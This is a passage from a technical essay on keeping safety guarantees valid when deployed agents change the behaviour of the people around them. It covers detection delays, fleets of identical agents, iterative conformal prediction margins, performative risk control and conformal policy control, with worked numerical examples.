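The coupling argument also limits how quickly any monitor can detect a change. After n steps, the chance that an alarm has gone off can differ between the two environments by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is no more than nδ. If δ is 0.0001 and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, any monitor needs at least about 19,000 steps for a 90% chance of detecting the change. In the earlier example, where people's reactions add a one-in-10,000 chance of a violation to each step, the chance that a violation has happened by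 then is about 85%.

The operator may learn of a small change in the environment only from the accident that the certificate was meant to prevent. That might be acceptable if the accident is a misplaced parcel, but not if it is a death or a leak of medical records. Withdrawing the agent may not undo the change either, because people remember how it behaved. Workers who are used to a robot that always stops may take the same risks around the forklift that replaces it.

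A monitor that blocks dangerous actions in advance, like the one designed by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, avoids some of this delay. However, what it blocks depends on failure rates from before deployment, so it needs its own check that those rates still hold.

### One agent among many

A single agent may barely change its environment. One car that follows a new route doesn't cause a traffic jam, and one shopping assistant doesn't lead sellers to rewrite their listings. If one copy of an agent shifts each step's transition probabilities by one in ten million, a certified risk of 0.1% over 1,000 steps rises to at most 0.11%.

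The argument fails when many copies share the same policy. If their effects add up, 1,000 copies together shift the probabilities by 0.0001, and the bound for each copy is again 10.1%. Differences between human drivers partly cancel out because some turn left where others turn right, but identical agents respond to the same situation in the same way. People also have more reason to learn how an agent behaves when they meet it every day.

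Copies of a deployed system are also part of one another's environment. An engineer who tests one delivery robot on an empty pavement learns little about a pavement with 50 of them, even if pedestrians never change their behaviour. A certificate for the fleet has to define the policy as the joint behaviour of all the robots, and the environment as the one they induce together. A certificate based on a trial of ten robots may stop applying when the company deploys a thousand, even though each robot runs the same software.

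## Can a guarantee be carried from one deployed policy to the next?

Engineers who certify a new policy with data from the old one can add a margin for how much the switch might change the environment. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues built a planning method on this idea. In their running example, a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a safety region around it, so its plan depends on the radius of that region. The radius must be large enough to cover the pedestrian's departures from the predicted path, but those departures depend on how the car drives. A new plan therefore requires a new radius, which leads to another plan.

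### Measuring the radius

The method uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record 99 walks and note the largest gap between the predicted and actual positions in each. They use the 90th smallest gap as the radius of the region around each predicted position. The next walk's largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of staying inside the region for the whole walk. The engineers don't need to know how pedestrians move, but the old and new walks must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities.

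Earlier work often assumed that the robot doesn't violate this condition. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) added conformal regions to a learned navigation policy and reduced its collisions by 80% in simulation. They assumed that the robot's actions don't change how other agents move. To check this, they compared prediction errors at different distances between agents and found little difference, except when the agents stayed far apart. This supports the assumption for their simulator, but not for a car whose speed affects whether people cross the road.

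### Adding a margin for the next plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues drop that assumption and proceed in rounds:

1. Start with a radius r so large that the first plan is known to be safe.
2. Run the plan many times and measure q, the radius that would have been enough for it.
3. Add a margin to q for how much farther people might stray from the prediction under the next plan.
4. Compute the next plan with the new radius, and repeat.

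The margin in step 3 depends on a plan that doesn't exist until step 4. One way around this is to use a single number, κ, which limits how far other people's paths can shift when the radius changes by one metre. It is the product of how strongly the plan responds to the radius and how strongly people respond to the plan. The new radius r′ must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is no larger than r, the smallest solution is

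r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In an experiment with drones, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 m and the measured q was about 1.31 m. The new radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. This leaves a margin of 2.51 m above the measured q, which is 0.6 times the reduction in the radius.

If q is larger than r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ). For example, if r is 1 m, q is 1.5 m and κ is 0.6, the new radius is 2.25 m. The radius grows by 1.25 m, although the shortfall was only 0.5 m, because enlarging the region also changes the plan, which may make people stray farther. If κ were 1 or more, the radius might never be large enough.

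### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem covers every round, not just the final plan. If κ is correct and the planner can find a plan for the new radius, then under the settings used in the experiments, engineers can be 95% confident that the next plan has at most a 10% chance of a violation per run.

To get this confidence, the method chooses a higher error from the ranking. With 1,000 runs, it takes the 939th smallest instead of the 900th. It needs at least 150 runs per round, or about 1.5 million if the allowed chance of a violation is reduced to 0.1%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses an exact binomial calculation for a similar guarantee, which would need only about 3,000 runs at that level.

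The 95% confidence also applies to each update separately. After 20 updates, the theorem no longer limits the chance that at least one failed. For 95% confidence in all 20 together, each would need 99.75% confidence, which with 1,000 runs means using the 955th smallest error.

The convergence theorem assumes that there is a radius r\* that exactly covers people's errors under the plan it produces. This is the counterpart of a performatively stable model. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to r\* by at most

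2κ/(1 − κ),

which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.2, the distance at least halves every round. At κ = 0.6, the factor is 3, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

κ resembles the ratio ρ from the theory of retraining. Both multiply the environment's response to the policy by the designer's response to the environment. Retraining converges when ρ is below 1, and a planner that simply used the latest q as its next radius would also converge for κ below 1, but its plans could be unsafe along the way.

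The stricter limit of 1/3 comes from the case where the radius has to grow. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 at κ = 0.6. If q were measured without error, a radius that started above r\* would never fall below it, because any smaller radius would be too small for its own plan. The radius would then only shrink, and it would converge for every κ below 1. In practice, sampling error can make it grow.

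κ limits how far each person's path can move, given the same intentions, while the sensitivity ε limits only how far outcomes move on average. The assumption about κ therefore fails if even one pedestrian in 10,000 reacts more strongly than κ allows.

### The car and the drones

Each round of the first experiment consists of 1,000 five-second simulations of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away as the car approaches, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used a predictor that does not account for this. They compared their method with three simpler ones.

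| Method | New data each round | Margin for the next plan | Runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | About the 90% target |
| No margin | Yes | No | Near zero at first, then recovered |
| First round's data only | No | Yes | Near zero |
| Data without interaction | No | No | Near zero |

The full method's radius shrank to about 0.78, and the car got closer to its goal at a lower cost. The two methods that used old data had a radius of about 0.54 and produced plans with an even lower cost, but the guarantee for those plans was false.

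Without the margin, the first update probably failed because the initial plan kept the car far from the pedestrian, who had little reason to move away. The measured errors were small, so the next plan brought the car much closer, and the pedestrian backed out of the predicted region. The pedestrian mostly left the region by moving away from the car, and leaving it doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the guarantee needs the margin than that dropping it causes accidents.

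In the second experiment, one drone flew among five others, with 200 runs per round. Its radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and about 1.02 m after five. Its reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The simpler methods earned less, including the two that kept a radius of 1.31 m. The radius settled even though κ = 0.6 is above the limit of 1/3, which is consistent with the weaker condition for a shrinking radius.

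No method had any collisions in this experiment. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had been trained to avoid collisions and reacted little to the change in policy. So the experiment shows that the method can safely reduce an overcautious margin, but not that the margin prevented any collisions.

The method measured q separately for each of the five drones and used the largest. The paper presents this as a way to keep all of them safe at once, but the theorem only limits each drone's chance of leaving its region to 10%. If the drones left in different runs, at least one would leave in up to half of all runs. Cherenson and Panagou avoid this problem for robot teams by giving each mission a single score. For example, they can require that at least four of five robots keep their tracking errors within bounds for the whole mission.

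### Where the assumptions may fail

The guarantee depends most on κ, which measures how strongly people respond to the plan and which nobody knows in advance. The paper gives a formula for κ, but the result can grow exponentially with the length of a run. In the car simulation, the formula gives about 190 if the car and pedestrian always stay at least the required 0.8 apart. By that figure, changing the car's velocity by one unit could move the pedestrian by 190 units. But the car can't push the pedestrian faster than one unit per second, so after five seconds the pedestrian's positions under any two plans can differ by at most 10 units.

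Engineers can instead try a range of radii and use the largest response they see, though this makes the guarantee somewhat less certain. Testing the radii is easy in a simulator. On a real street, engineers would have to drive with small radii to learn whether they are safe, which is the risk the method is meant to avoid.

The method also assumes that people respond smoothly, but a pedestrian may cross if the gap in traffic is four seconds and wait if it is slightly shorter. A tiny change in the car's speed then moves the pedestrian's path by the width of the road, and no κ below 1 describes this.

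The first plan must already be safe, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing a radius large enough for any plan the car is allowed to make. This is overly cautious, as worst-case certification is, at least in the first round.

The plans are also fixed before each run, so the car doesn't revise its plan, as a real car would, when the pedestrian does something unexpected. Fixed plans make the analysis easier because engineers can compare two plans action by action. A policy that responds to people creates a second feedback loop within each run, which the theorem doesn't cover.

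Finally, every run in a round must be an independent draw from the same distribution. This allows pedestrians to react to the car during a run, but not to learn from earlier runs. Workers who gradually get used to a robot would break this assumption even if the robot's policy never changed. New measurements would eventually reveal the change in their behavior, but the certificate could be wrong until then. If people's habits settle under a fixed policy, engineers could wait for that before measuring q, but they would also need a κ that includes the long-term reaction.

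### Controlling risk with a single cutoff

A bank can use a similar margin without modelling anyone's movements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider a bank that approves low-risk loan applications automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. A strictness setting λ determines the cutoff. At λ = 1, people review every application, so the automatic system makes no mistakes. The bank then lowers λ in stages. Each new setting λ′ must satisfy

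measured loss at λ′ + allowance for sampling error + g(λ − λ′) ≤ limit,

where the loss counts automatically approved applicants who later fall seriously behind on payments. The last term guards against applicants' reaction to the new cutoff. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the allowance is 0.04 and g is 1.4. Even if the old data show no losses at all, the bank can lower λ by at most 0.26/1.4, or about 0.19, in the first round.

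The guarantee holds if g is at least the maximum change in loss that applicants' reactions can cause per unit of change in λ. Then, with a chosen probability, every setting along the way stays within the limit, and the final one isn't much stricter than necessary. This is stronger than having the same confidence in each round separately.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that got them approved. The applicants' reaction was at most 1.38, measured on the same scale as g. As the theorem predicts, the final loss stayed within the limit when g was above 1.38. It also stayed within the limit for some smaller values, such as 0.5. A larger g made the process safer but slower.

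Rare, severe losses are harder to control. To limit the average of the worst 10% of losses, the researchers had to set g to ten times the measured reaction, and they used 10,000 applicants per round instead of 2,000. They acknowledge that the strength of the reaction is usually unknown and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field.

### Guarantees after retraining settles

Some methods aim for a guarantee only at the stable point. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that holds once the robot and the agents around it stop changing their behaviour. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study when such guarantees are possible for predictive models. They measure the population's reaction by K, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model.

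If a model is within τ of the stable one and a region is calibrated on that model's data, the region's coverage falls by at most Kτ at the stable point. With K = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, a 90% region would still contain at least 89% of outcomes. When K is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − K)², up to logarithmic factors, which is four times as much as without feedback at K = 0.5 and 100 times as much at K = 0.9.

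When K is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful regions for every population. The proof compares two populations in which a forecast θ leads to an outcome of 1 with probability θ + h or θ − h, where h is tiny and the probability is kept between h and 1 − h. No method can reliably distinguish the two from a limited sample. But retraining gradually raises the forecast to 1 − h in the first population and lowers it to h in the second, and the forecast is stable at those values. A region that works for both populations must include both possible outcomes, so it is uninformative. Under squared loss, K and ρ are both 1 in this example, so the guarantee fails exactly where the convergence theorem for retraining stops applying.

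### Guarantees on average over time

Adaptive conformal prediction requires no limit on how people react. It widens the prediction region after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should switch to a more cautious policy.

Suppose the target is a 10% miss rate and the step size is a tenth of the largest possible error. Each miss then widens the region by 9% of that largest error, and each success narrows it by 1%. Over any 1,000 steps, the miss rate is at most 11.1%, however the environment behaves. Over 20 steps, though, the bound is 65%, and the region could miss about a dozen times in a row before it became wide enough to cover every error. A guarantee on the long-run average may be enough for a delivery estimate, but it isn't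 enough for a self-driving car, because later successes don't undo a collision.

If the robot's actions affect later data, Huang and colleagues also assume that its policy is "eventually safe". This means that after enough errors, the robot can fall back on behaviour that makes its predictions reliable again, such as slowing down.

The method was tested in a highway simulator where each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. When the speed limit rose from the 30 m/s used in training to 40 m/s, a policy trained to drive fast lasted 19.4 seconds on average. The switching policy lasted 37.8 seconds, but its average speed was 23.9 m/s, compared with 35.1 m/s for the fast policy. Policies that learned how to use the conformal estimate did worse than the switching policy.

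### Changes caused by the agent's own choices

An agent can also change its data by choosing different actions. For example, a model that designs proteins determines which ones a laboratory tests, so it affects its later data even though it doesn't change the chemistry. Clara Fannjiang and co-authors extended conformal prediction to one round of this process in 2022, and Drew Prinster and co-authors extended it to many rounds in 2024. These methods give valid regions for a fixed policy, but using the regions to choose a policy invalidates the guarantee.

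*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by limiting how far a new policy can depart from one already known to be safe. Suppose a cautious medical chatbot gives detailed answers 10% of the time and brief ones otherwise, while a new version gives detailed answers 80% of the time. If 20% of detailed answers and 1% of brief ones contain a false claim, the error rate would rise from 2.9% to 16.2%. The developer can estimate the new rate from the cautious chatbot's records by giving its detailed answers eight times their usual weight.

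The method then caps how much more likely the new policy can make any answer than the old one did. In this example, a cap that allows detailed answers 20% of the time gives an error rate of 4.8%, which meets a limit of 5%. The method chooses the loosest cap that meets the limit after allowing for sampling error. The guarantee holds on average, apart from a term that depends on how much a single record can change the cap.

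Prinster and colleagues tried the method on a small language model that proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. A moderate limit on this share also led to better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method works because the developer can calculate how likely each policy is to choose any action. It assumes that an action in a given situation still has the same consequences, and that the mix of situations doesn't change. If patients start to trust the chatbot's detailed answers and stop seeing doctors, a false claim may do more harm than before. The developer can't predict this by reweighting the old records, which predate any reaction to the new policy.

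### Language-model agents among people

To use a margin like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues for a language-model agent, a developer would need a way to measure how much two policies differ and an upper bound on how strongly people react to that difference. Prinster and colleagues cap differences in the policies' behaviour instead of their weights, but small differences multiply over long tasks. If each action can be up to 1% more likely than before, a sequence of 1,000 actions can be up to about 21,000 times as likely.

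Performative risk control seems easier to adapt because it needs only one adjustable setting. For example, a company could require human approval for every refund at first, then let its agent approve refunds of up to $10, then $20, then $30. If wrongful refunds rise by 0.1 percentage points at each step, the company might expect a further rise of about 0.2 points at $50. But if organized fraud becomes worthwhile at $40, the rate could jump to 5%. The company would have chosen g from data that didn't include the most important reaction.

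The company might improve the estimate of g by deliberately varying the policy, as Gao and colleagues do to estimate how data respond to a model. It would have to keep each version in use long enough for people to adapt, and separate the groups so that fraudsters couldn't share what they learned. Even then, the results would cover only the range of limits it had tried.

Adaptive conformal prediction does not require estimating g, but it needs quick and reliable feedback. It could suit an agent that predicts delivery times, because customers soon find out whether the prediction was right. It would be much less useful for preventing leaks of private data, which a company may not discover for months. Until then, the method would count each leak as a success and allow the agent to take more risks.
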